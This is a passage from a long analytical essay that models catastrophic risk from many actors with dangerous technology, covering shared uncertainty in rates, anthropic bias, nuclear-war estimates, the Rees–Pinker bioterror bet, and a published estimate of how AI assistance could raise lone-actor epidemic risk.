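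Each person with a copy of a model adds another chance of catastrophe every year. Suppose 100,000 people use a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The combined hazard rate is 10% a year. If the developer runs the model as a service, discovers the danger after a year and shuts it down, the cumulative probability of catastrophe stops at 9.5%. If the weights are public and nothing else changes, it reaches 63% after ten years.

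Supporters of open release can reply that an old model should become less dangerous as newer systems provide better defences. If the chance per holder halved every two years, the cumulative probability would never exceed about 25%. Release would still be irreversible, but the danger would fade. Whether this is realistic again depends on the field. A new AI system may protect computers against everything an old one can do, but the example of the protein predictor suggests that newer systems might not give the same protection in biology.

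Hendrycks and colleagues describe advocates of unrestricted development who want American companies to keep publishing powerful models. These advocates say AI favours defenders, so the models pose no real security threat even if China or terrorists use them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this neither credible nor coherent, arguing that attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. Their objection is strong for models that could help someone make a pandemic, but much weaker for models that can't do this and are good at finding and repairing software flaws. Releasing those widely would help companies that could not otherwise afford good defences.

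Openness also has benefits that the formula leaves out. Outsiders can examine a public model and find problems that its developer missed or concealed, and no company or government can cut users off from it. For this reason, Buterin considers closed development a mild form of centralized control, although he expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway.

A plan that relies on only a few people having a model depends on good security, because a private model can be stolen. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a hacker who knew of one otherwise unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, could spy on most AI companies. A thief who obtained a model's weights could use them without any of the developer's safeguards and could pass them on.

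### Whether a few holders would each be more dangerous

Reducing the number of holders lowers the total risk only if it does not make the remaining holders too much more dangerous. If 1,000 holders each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is 9.5%. Ten holders with a 1% chance each pose about the same total risk. At 0.1% each, the risk falls to 1%, but at 5% each it rises to 40%. Going from 1,000 holders to ten therefore lowers the risk as long as each remaining holder is less than 100 times as dangerous as the average holder was before.

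With fewer rivals, p may rise, because each holder would have more power and fewer systems to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their AI if falling behind seemed worse. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If three powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 27%. When colleagues of the physicist Arthur Compton wondered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he set the limit for acceptable risk at three in a million. Three powers that each took that risk would together face a chance of about one in 110,000.

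A few large organizations are much easier to watch than thousands of small ones. Governments also have a great deal to lose, so they usually respond to threats, unlike the apocalyptic residual. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this when they argue that fear of sabotage would deter a country from trying to dominate the world with AI. Their policy would keep AI away from the people hardest to deter, so the average holder might become less dangerous as the number of holders fell. But rivals could misread one another's intentions, and an attack on a data centre could lead to a wider war.

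Reducing the number of holders may also exchange one kind of catastrophe for another. Every extra holder adds to the danger that somebody releases a pathogen, but extra holders may be the best protection against one company or government seizing permanent control, since it would have to overcome all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could use surveillance to build an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A government need not apply the same policy to every kind of AI. It could restrict systems that can design pathogens and still encourage many companies to build the rest.

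If neither adding defenders nor limiting access makes AI safe enough, the remaining option is a temporary halt, and the same formula applies. In the earlier table, going from 1,000 systems back to ten would reduce the yearly risk from 39% to 5% if s falls as 1/√n. If s falls as 1/n², it would raise the risk from 0.05% to 5%, because it would remove defenders. Buterin's proposed cut in computing power would be about as large, so whether it helped would depend on how much of the defence relied on AI by then.

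Buterin and Hendrycks agree that such controls should be built into the chips, but they would give the controls' operators different powers. Hendrycks and colleagues want chips that an authority can disable individually, for example after smugglers have moved them to another country. Buterin would require industrial AI chips to receive weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Because the approval would cover every chip or none, the authorities could not switch off their rivals' machines while keeping their own running, but they also could not stop a single dangerous project without stopping all the others.

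## What changes when the chances are linked or unknown

Eleven AI systems are no safer than one if a single flaw makes them all fail together. Such links can change the risk from a million people just as much. If each person has exactly a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and they act independently, the risk of catastrophe in the first year is 63%. Other assumptions with the same average chance give anything from under 5% to 100%.

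### A rate that nobody knows

Nobody has measured how often people with a civilization-ending technology would use it successfully. That rate depends partly on facts that are the same for everyone, such as how hard a pathogen is to make and how well air filters and hospitals would contain it. Anyone who misjudges those facts misjudges the risk from all million actors at once. This is shared uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a rate that applies to every actor.

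Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology works, in which case each actor's p is one in 100,000; otherwise p is zero. The average p is still one in a million. But catastrophe is almost certain if the technology works, because np is then 10, and impossible if it doesn't, so the overall risk is about 10%, not 63%.

The expected number of catastrophes is one under both assumptions. With shared uncertainty, however, they all fall in the dangerous case, where we would expect ten. The nine after the first raise the average but don't change the chance of having at least one catastrophe.

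Mathematicians call this effect Jensen's inequality. As np grows, the chance of survival, e^(−np), falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Lowering np from 1 to 0 raises survival by 63 percentage points, but raising it from 1 to 2 lowers survival by only 23. Someone who thinks 0 and 2 equally likely should therefore put the chance of survival at 57%, the average of 100% and 13.5%, rather than the 37% they would get from the average np of 1. For any curve that bends this way, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. Uncertainty about a shared rate can therefore raise the calculated chance of survival but not lower it, as long as the average rate stays the same.

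This limits how far Bostrom can rely on the law of large numbers. The law does not help us find the rate, and adding more actors does not average out our uncertainty about it.

### What safe years reveal

A rate that must be either dangerous or zero is a crude way to describe ignorance. Statisticians often use the gamma distribution for an unknown rate, because it spreads the probability over all positive values. It has two parameters, a shape a and a rate b, and its average is a/b. Averaging e^(−np) over the distribution gives the chance of survival:

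(1 + n/b)^(−a)

With a = 0.1 and b = 100,000, the average p is one in a million. The chance of surviving a year with a million actors is 11^(−0.1), or 79%, so the risk of catastrophe is 21%. These parameters describe someone who is very unsure about p, with an even chance that it is below six in a billion and a 17% chance that it is above one in a million.

The result depends heavily on how unsure we are. In the next table, the average stays at one in a million and only the shape of the distribution changes. The middle column compares the standard deviation, a measure of spread, with the average.

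| Shape a | Standard deviation ÷ average | Risk in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 61% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 21% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 4.5% |

The simple formula is good enough if we know p to within about a third, but it greatly overstates the risk if p could easily be many times higher or lower than its average.

It also overstates how quickly the risk grows with the number of actors. With a = 0.1, ten million actors bring the risk to 37%, and a billion bring it to 60%, which is still a little less than the risk from one million actors at a known rate.

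Every safe draw is evidence that the rate is low. After n safe draws, the gamma distribution keeps its shape, but b + n replaces b, so the estimated rate falls from a/b to

a/(b + n)

If a million actors get through one year without a catastrophe, that adds a million safe draws to the evidence. With a = 0.1, the estimate of p drops from one in a million to one in 11 million. The actors are as dangerous as before, but we have learned that p is probably not one of the highest values we thought possible.

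An uncertain constant hazard therefore looks to an observer like a falling one. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this result to explain why people in experiments behave as though the hazard of losing a promised reward falls the longer they wait. If the hazard were constant and its rate known, the reward's value should shrink by the same proportion for each extra day of waiting. People who do not know the rate have reason to behave differently, since a reward that has lasted a month is probably fairly safe. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* expresses the same result as a formula, with an average chance of survival of 1/(1 + kt) after a time t, where k is a constant. This is the gamma formula with a shape of 1.

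*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a forum post, argues that forecasters wrongly extend an expert's estimate for the coming year over a century, as if they were flipping a coin of known bias. If the chance of nuclear war is 5% every year, the chance of avoiding war for 100 years is 0.6%. The chance is 17% in the post's alternative model, which also starts at 5% but lowers the estimate as peaceful years go by. Using a gamma distribution with a shape of 1 for the yearly risk gives the same figure, and after 40 peaceful years the estimate falls to 1.7% a year. The post chose 5% to make the difference easy to see. With more realistic inputs, the risk of nuclear war over a century is 76% in the coin-flip model and 57% in the model that revises its estimate.

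The same mistake can also be made in reverse. Converting a 57% risk over a century into a constant yearly rate gives 0.8%, but the forecaster who reached 57% by lowering the yearly estimate after each safe year would have started at about 1.4%. Spreading a long forecast evenly over the years therefore understates the near-term risk.

The expert forecasts that Clancy used implied that the hazard from engineered pathogens would fall about sevenfold after 2050, but an expert could give those forecasts without expecting defences to improve. For example, she might think there is a 9.3% chance that such pathogens pose a constant hazard of 6.8% a year from 2030 onwards, and otherwise no hazard. Her forecasts would then imply an average of 0.36% a year until 2050 and 0.05% a year from 2050 to 2100, as the experts' did. If the hazard existed, it would probably have caused a disaster by 2050, so reaching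 2050 without one would make her more confident that there was no hazard. We therefore can't tell from the forecasts alone whether an expert reasons this way or expects the time of perils to end.

Learning from safe years works only if the past resembles the future. In the discussion below the post on nuclear war, one participant says that the same kind of model should not be used over very long periods, because the underlying risk changes. A new technology can make decades of safety nearly irrelevant. If there is a 10% chance that the record is no guide at all, no number of safe years can push the estimate below a tenth of its starting value. (Survivorship bias is a further problem, since nobody is left to record a failure.)

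### People who are dangerous from the start

The actors may also differ in lasting ways. Suppose that one person in a million is certain to use the technology within a year of getting it, and nobody else ever will. Each of our million actors independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being such a person. The chance that the group contains no such person is 37%, so the risk in the first year is again 63%.

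If the first year passes safely, the group contains nobody who would use the technology, so these million people will never cause a catastrophe. The overall chance of survival stays at 37% until new people gain access. If everyone instead had a constant chance of one in a million each year, it would fall to 13.5% after two years. With fixed types, survival depends on how many people have ever had access, not on how many years each has had it, so adding 100,000 new people a year would take ten years to lower it to 13.5%.

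Demographers study a similar effect. Vaupel and Yashin point out in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that the individuals at highest risk tend to die or leave a group first, so the group's death rate can follow a quite different pattern from any member's risk. The group may seem to be getting safer when only its membership has changed. Would-be attackers could drop out in the same way if most attempts fail. If 100 of the million are willing, and each makes one attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Once the police have arrested everyone who tried and failed, no willing attackers remain.

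Most real cases probably lie in between. Some people may be dangerous all their lives, while others become dangerous after an illness, a bereavement or years in an extremist group. Ćirković's comparison of the apocalyptic residual to the richest 1%, whose membership is always changing, favours a model in which the same million people pose a fresh risk each year. If the danger is a fixed trait, a laboratory can do most of its screening when it hires people. But if the danger comes and goes, someone who passed every check may be dangerous five years later, and only continued monitoring would detect the change.

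### Does variety always shorten survival?

Sotos gives every actor the same known chance P and calls the resulting survival times a civilization's "best-case outcome" for that average. He argues that any model that let P vary around its mean would predict a shorter survival time, and he supports this with the case of one actor who is certain to attack.

When each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe is known, differences among the actors raise the overall risk, but only slightly unless a few people account for most of the danger. Suppose a million people have an average chance of one in a million each. If they are all equally dangerous, the overall risk is 63.2%. If only 100 of them pose any danger, with a 1% chance each, it is 63.4%. The risk rises to 65% with ten people at 10% each, 75% with two at 50% each, and 100% with one person who is certain to cause a catastrophe.

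Sotos's claim fails if the uncertainty is about a rate that all the actors share. Sotos bases the claim on the formula for survival after y years with E actors, (1 − P)^(Ey), and on the exponent being positive. But the result depends on whether the exponent is greater than 1. If it is, the formula is convex in P, so by Jensen's inequality, uncertainty about P with the same mean raises the average chance of survival. With a million actors, the exponent reaches a million in the first year.

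Treating each year's risk as independent also fails if the actors differ and we do not know which types are present. In the first year, the risk is the same whether each person has a one-in-a-million chance of acting or a one-in-a-million chance of being someone who certainly will. After that, the risk is lower in the second case, because a safe year rules out the dangerous type.

The table compares all these assumptions. The average chance per actor in the first year is one in a million in every row, and nobody gains or loses access.

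| What we assume about the million actors | Risk over 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is certain to act | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All have the same known rate | 63% | 86% | 99.995% |
| Each may be someone certain to act | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Shared gamma rate, a = 0.1 | 21% | 26% | 37% |
| Shared rate, 10% chance of being high, otherwise zero | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The known, equal rate is therefore better than the case in the first row but much worse than those in the last two, which come closer to describing our ignorance about a technology that does not exist yet.

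Variation between civilizations also weakens Sotos's explanation for why we see no sign of others. His figure of one survivor in 10^24 after 80 median lifetimes holds only if every civilization faces the same hazard. If the hazard varies, the safest civilizations last much longer. If it follows a gamma distribution with shape 10, where the standard deviation is only about a third of the average, one civilization in 200 million would still be alive after 80 median lifetimes. If each of the 10^24 stars in the visible universe had started with a civilization, about five million billion would remain. With a shape of 1, one in 81 would survive.

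Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, observe that self-destruction can explain why we see no other civilizations only if it is extremely reliable, because far too many would survive if only 99% destroyed themselves. They think the paradox itself comes from treating an unknown rate as known.

### The same mistake about aliens

Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this amounts to claiming complete certainty about factors that are barely understood.

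Sandberg and colleagues demonstrate the error with a simplified example. The chance that a given star produces a civilization is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. By that estimate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance it has none is 3.7 × 10^−44. But when they drew the nine factors at random many times, 21% of the resulting galaxies were empty. A few low values are enough to make the product tiny for every star at once.

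Each star here is like one attempt, and an empty galaxy corresponds to a civilization that survives. Scott Alexander's *SSC Journal Club*, a blog post on the paper, makes the same point with a coin flip. If God creates ten billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails, the average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

Using their own estimates for the real factors, Sandberg and colleagues get an average of 27 million civilizations per galaxy and a median of 0.32. They put the probability that the expected number is below one at 52%, even before accounting for the lack of any detection. A minority of cases in which life is common raises the average.

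How far this applies to catastrophes depends on how unsure we are about p. For the rate at which life begins, Sandberg and colleagues use a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^50. Murders and bomb-making happen often enough to count, so nobody could be that unsure about their rates. The effectiveness of a weapon that nobody has built is much harder to estimate. It may also be zero, and that possibility accounts for most of the drop in risk from 63% to 10%.

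### Imitation

Draws can also be linked because one event changes the chance of the next. Bostrom thinks more people would choose an act of mass destruction if their culture had made it a familiar option (a "culturally salient affordance"). He says a nuclear attack by one individual would make such acts a familiar option everywhere.

If each attack inspires an average of m others, and each of those inspires m more, one spontaneous attack leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) attacks, counting the first. The total doubles if m is 0.5 and rises tenfold if m is 0.9. If m reaches 1, the chain can continue until willing people or targets run out. In the earlier example of easily made atomic bombs, civilization could survive 80 attacks but not 300. If each attack inspired 0.75 others, 80 spontaneous attacks would become 320 on average.

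Here, imitation both adds attacks and makes them cluster. To isolate the effect of clustering, we can hold the average at one attack a year and change only how the attacks are linked.

| How attacks are linked | At least one in a year | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, known rate | 63% | 1 in 9 million |
| Shared gamma rate, a = 0.1 | 21% | 2.8% |
| Shared rate, 10% chance of being high, otherwise zero | 10% | 5.4% |
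| Always in groups of ten | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Positive correlation means that one failure makes others more likely. For a given average number of failures, it lowers the chance of at least one and raises the chance of many at once. Its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many failures a catastrophe requires. If a single pathogen can end civilization, correlation lowers the risk. If it takes hundreds of bombs, there may be a serious chance of disaster even when the average number of failures is low, because many could happen together. Copies of one AI model raise the same issue, since their failures may be correlated.

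In the single-incident case, only failed or limited attacks can be copied, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to imitate it. But a failed release that makes the news could still show thousands of people that such an attack is possible, and perhaps also what the first attacker did wrong.

### Learning from near misses

Failed attacks also alert defenders. Even in his bleak scenario, where atomic bombs are easy to make, Bostrom expects that governments could probably find the political will to try to eliminate the bomb materials after a few cities were destroyed. Sotos leaves near misses and their psychological effects out of his model, but he mentions that P might change if a planet's inhabitants saw a neighbouring planet destroy itself.

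Suppose ten of our million actors make an attempt in a year, one after another, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The average per actor is again one in a million, and if nobody learns anything, the risk is 65%. If the first failure prompts the defenders to cut the success rate to 1%, the risk drops to 18%. Now suppose the failure also inspires ten more people to try. With 20 attempts, the risk would be 88% without learning, but it is 26% with learning. In this example, the warning helps the defenders more than the imitators. The first attempt accounts for 10 of the 26 percentage points, because it comes before the defenders have a failure to learn from.

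It is optimistic to assume that defences improve tenfold between attempts. Copying a method may take weeks, but a government may need years to deploy a defence. If all ten attempts come before the new defences are ready, the risk is still 65%.

A near miss should also raise our estimate of the rate. If we thought there was a 90% chance that a technology could not work, an attack that almost succeeded would prove us wrong and raise our estimate of the danger about tenfold. In the gamma model, the estimate after a year is a/(b + n) if there are no events and (a + 1)/(b + n) if there is one. With a = 0.1 and a million actors, counting a near miss as a full event leaves the estimate at one in a million, exactly where it began, instead of one in 11 million. The response to the near miss would have to reduce the danger by a factor of 11 to bring our estimate down to what it would have been after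 a quiet year.

Societies can also take a long time to recover. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a blog essay on the mathematics of human survival, observes that a population still rebuilding after one disaster is vulnerable to smaller ones. It cites ecological research, which generally finds that species are more likely to die out when bad years come in runs, since the run can last longer than the recovery. This fits the general rule, because extinction here takes several disasters close together. The essay adds that human responses can have lasting effects "both positive and negative". A disaster might leave behind better laboratories and stricter controls, or hostile governments that no longer share information about new diseases.

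### If the rate might be high

Shared uncertainty lowers the risk in these examples, but it also sets a minimum. If there is a 10% chance that the shared rate is high enough to make catastrophe nearly certain, the overall risk is at least about 10%, however safe the other possibilities are. In general, it cannot be lower than

(chance that the rate is high) × (risk if it is high)

A participant in the discussion of nuclear forecasts adds that the risk cannot be higher than the chance that the world is vulnerable at all. This maximum is close to the minimum when every possible rate is either zero or very high. In that case, finding out whether the world is vulnerable is much more useful than arguing about the exact value of p.

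Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to arguments that something is safe. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues think one in 1,000 is an optimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

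A flawed premise can affect every calculation that relies on it. Before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of four to eight megatons. Bostrom recounts that they assumed only one of the two main forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have caught the error. A second, independent argument helps much more. If two independent arguments for safety each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%.

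Ord and colleagues point out that uncertainty raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. An np of 10 gives a 99.995% chance of catastrophe, but nobody should be that sure about the real world. If there is a 30% chance that the technology cannot exist or that defenders would stop it, the chance of catastrophe can't be much above 70%.

The minimum is also hard to reduce by limiting access. With a known rate, halving the number of actors from a million lowers the risk from 63% to 39%. If there is a 10% chance that p is one in 100,000 and p is otherwise zero, the same cut lowers the risk only from 10% to 9.9%, because a catastrophe would still be almost certain with half a million actors if the technology worked. Getting the risk below 1% would require cutting the number of actors about a hundredfold, or finding evidence that the technology almost certainly does not work.

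Someone who doesn't accept that catastrophe is nearly certain may still have to accept a large risk. A reader who gives Bostrom's hypothesis only a one-in-ten chance of being true should expect about a one-in-ten chance of devastation if technology keeps advancing and the world stays in its semi-anarchic default condition. To lower that estimate to one in 1,000, the reader would have to be 99.9% sure that no technology that would cause such devastation remains to be discovered.

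## How many people would try, and how many could succeed

Whether the world is vulnerable depends partly on how many people would try to cause a catastrophe and how many of them could succeed. There is some evidence on both, but most of it comes from decades when very few people had the means to cause one.

### The record of attempts

Few groups have set out to kill most of humanity. Aum Shinrikyo wanted biological weapons specifically to cause human extinction, and R.I.S.E. hoped to protect nature by destroying most of the human race, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie recount in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017).

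Aum spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the non-profit research organization GovAI. The cult failed several times to make biological agents and then made the nerve gas sarin. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. A contagious disease would have threatened their own supporters too, and this risk may deter most organized groups. People who act alone have fewer allies to worry about. The philosopher Émile Torres, who has collected cases of people who want to cause such harm, found online communities that discuss using pathogens and accept that anyone might die.

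Smaller attacks are common enough to count. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 24 crimes involving biological agents between 1990 and 2015, and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, about one a year of each. Many were hoaxes or threats. The crimes killed one person in total. The only terrorist incident that killed anybody was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 240 million times that death toll.

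Obtaining a weapon is more common than using one to kill. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 263 of which succeeded. Among individuals who wanted biological agents, 10 out of 48 obtained them. The true success rates are probably lower, since failed attempts are less likely to be noticed.

The same gap in the records means more people may have tried than anyone has counted. Police do not have to report every plot they stop, and some people give up before anyone notices. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti they believed that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it.

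### What the quiet years rule out

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. If we count each of the fifty years up to 2025 as a trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the yearly chance of one. The record hardly helps us choose among much lower rates. Fifty years without such an epidemic would happen 61% of the time if the chance were 1% a year, and 93% of the time if it were 0.15%.

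Counting attempts instead of years lets us estimate s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Hardly any of the 42 terrorist incidents were serious efforts to start an epidemic. If all of them had been, their failure would put s below about 7%. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed past cases for Righetti, found about two science graduates in thirty years who might plausibly have turned to contagious agents if they had been able to. Even if both had tried and failed, that would rule out only values of s above 78%.

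All these bounds come from a period when few people could have carried out such an attack. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could do so today. If there had been that many throughout the fifty years, which is a generous assumption, the record would cover about 4.5 million person-years. The rule of three would then put each capable person's chance of causing an epidemic below 0.67 in a million per year. If a million people became capable, that bound would still allow up to a 49% chance of an epidemic each year.

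### What survivors cannot see

The record of past disasters is also flawed because someone must be alive to read it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the resulting gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow". Let P be the chance that a certain kind of catastrophe struck a planet in its past, and Q the chance that the planet still has intelligent observers if the catastrophe happened.

Imagine 100 planets like the Earth, with P at 50% and Q at 10%. Fifty planets escape the catastrophe. Of the fifty that suffer it, only five still have observers. So 55 planets have somebody to look back, and only five of these, or 9%, find a catastrophe in their history. If the observers take that frequency at face value, they will underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. In general, the factor is

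(1 − P + PQ) / Q

and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

The bias is therefore severe only for events that leave almost nobody alive. Bostrom's devastation could leave 85% of the population alive. With P at 50% and Q at 85%, observers would find such an event in the past of 46% of inhabited planets, close to the true rate of 50%. An epidemic that killed 10,000 people would leave nearly everyone alive to remember it. The absence of terrorist epidemics is therefore real but weak evidence about how likely they are, while humanity's survival so far is much harder to interpret.

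How far to correct for this is open to dispute. Survival is likelier on a safe planet than on a dangerous one, so by the ordinary rules of evidence survivors have some reason to think theirs is safe. One objection is that survivors could not have observed anything but survival. Even if that is right, it justifies only disregarding the clean record, not thinking the danger is high. Any estimate would then have to come from other evidence, such as near misses.

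### Few holders and many years

Few states have nuclear weapons, but the record is long, and near misses are the main evidence about nuclear war. The world has gone 80 years without a nuclear attack, so the rule of three puts the hazard below about 4% a year. If the hazard had been 1% a year throughout, the chance of at least one nuclear war would have been 1 − 0.99^80, or 55%. The chance of no nuclear war would have been 45%, so the record is consistent with a 1% hazard.

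No full-scale nuclear war has ever happened, so researchers break the path to one into steps that have happened or are at least easier to imagine. The engineer Martin Hellman did this in 2008 for a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, a rate of 6% a year, and assumed that a third of such events would do so. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this would grow into full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or between 1.6% and 33% over 80 years. This estimate leaves out the other ways a war could start.

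Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) studied another, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. They combined the rate of false alarms with the chances that an alarm would pass each stage of checking and that leaders would then decide to launch. Their central estimates were about 1% a year, but the plausible range spanned more than a factor of a hundred.

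In both models, each draw is an event involving two governments, such as a crisis or an alarm. Because the danger comes from how pairs of states treat each other, dividing the total risk by the nine nuclear states would mean little. It would be more useful to know how many crises to expect and how each might end.

### A bet on a million casualties

Two well-known scientists have bet on the danger from biology, where the number of capable people is growing. The astronomer Martin Rees, who first wrote about the danger in 2002, predicted on the website Long Bets that a single case of bioterrorism or "bioerror" (an accident with the same effect as an attack) would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with a stake of $400 for charity.

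Their reasons concerned different parts of np. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. Pinker answered that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and only a fraction of them have the necessary knowledge, skill and discipline. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), Pinker replied that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance. Rees replied that one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

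Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so its outcome depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak from a Wuhan laboratory.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if at least two of 11 named public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley described this rule in *The Spectator* two years later. They had taken it from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which resolved the question as "No", so Pinker won under the agreed terms.

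Neither man thought this settled the science. Ridley complained that most of the agencies would never have taken a position either way. Rees told him that the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put its probability at 60%. In *Betting men*, a letter to the magazine, Pinker (2024) explained that a bet needs a fixed criterion and deadline, while a scientist should keep weighing all the evidence. A few weeks after the deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence and no new evidence (Fortune, 2025). Its view would not have counted even before the deadline, because it is not a health agency. In June 2025, an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, according to *COVID's origins*, by 23 of the group's original members.

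Even an undisputed win for Pinker would have told us little about the rate. The event would be more likely than not within 18 years if its annual chance were at least about 4%, but 18 years without it rule out only annual chances above about 17%. If the virus did come from a laboratory, that is evidence about accidents in legitimate research, not about how many people want to start a pandemic on purpose.

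### From the number of people to a yearly chance

Righetti's report brings Rees's and Pinker's considerations into a single calculation. It covers "lone wolf" attacks, carried out by one person or a group of up to five, that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
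- the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside one
- the share who would put at least a month's work into it in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

The first three together give n, the number of capable people. The next two give each person's chance per year, p.

Righetti then asks how the figures would change if future AI systems met two conditions. First, their help would add 10 percentage points to the share of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) who could make a virus as complex as influenza. Second, it would enable such people to draw up attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. The scenario assumes no new safeguards. In the table, arrows mark the figures that change with AI help, and the last row is the product of the others.

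| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

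(The report's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but its calculation treats these figures as success rates. Its summary also gives 33% in place of 26%.)

The last row adds up to about 0.008 releases a year today, or one every 120 years. With AI help, the total rises to 0.057, or one every 18 years. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1% a year. Righetti's own simulations, which draw each input from a range, give 0.15% and 1.0%.

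If the annual rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic over thirty years would be 4.4% without AI help (1 − 0.9985^30) and 26% with it (1 − 0.99^30). The median wait would fall from about 460 years to about 70.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% today and 0.15% to 13% with AI help. Over thirty years, these ranges become 0.6% to 34% and 4.4% to 98%. The low end of the range with AI help equals the central estimate for today.

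Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and supplied their own inputs. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6% a year, which compound to 3% and 17% over thirty years.

Most of these epidemics would be far smaller than the catastrophes that concern Bostrom. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, about 1/500 of Bostrom's threshold. Averaged over all years, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At the US government's valuation of a life, the increase amounts to about $100 billion in harm a year, which Righetti notes would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety framework.

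A third scenario adds AI systems that help find new dangerous viruses. This raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year because the epidemics would be deadlier.

### Which inputs drive the result

In the model, the smallest group, the 150,000 biologists, accounts for about three quarters of the expected releases today, because biologists are more capable and are assumed to be more willing to try. With AI help, the biologists' share falls to about a fifth, and STEM graduates account for 60%.

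In the AI scenario, the number of capable people increases about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk increases only sevenfold because the newcomers are less inclined to attack than the biologists. Both figures for n lie within the range that Rees predicted, and 89,000 is about half of Sotos's count of published authors.

Part of the increase comes from more people trying. Righetti assumes that people without biology doctorates would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI could help them. If AI raised only their ability, the risk would rise to about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%.

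By contrast, the model has no separate adjustment for AI's help with planning. AI would make the practical obstacles easier to overcome, but it would also bring in less able people than those who can make a virus without help. Righetti assumes these two effects roughly cancel, so he leaves the figures in that row unchanged. If they do not cancel, the risk from STEM graduates and others rises or falls in proportion.

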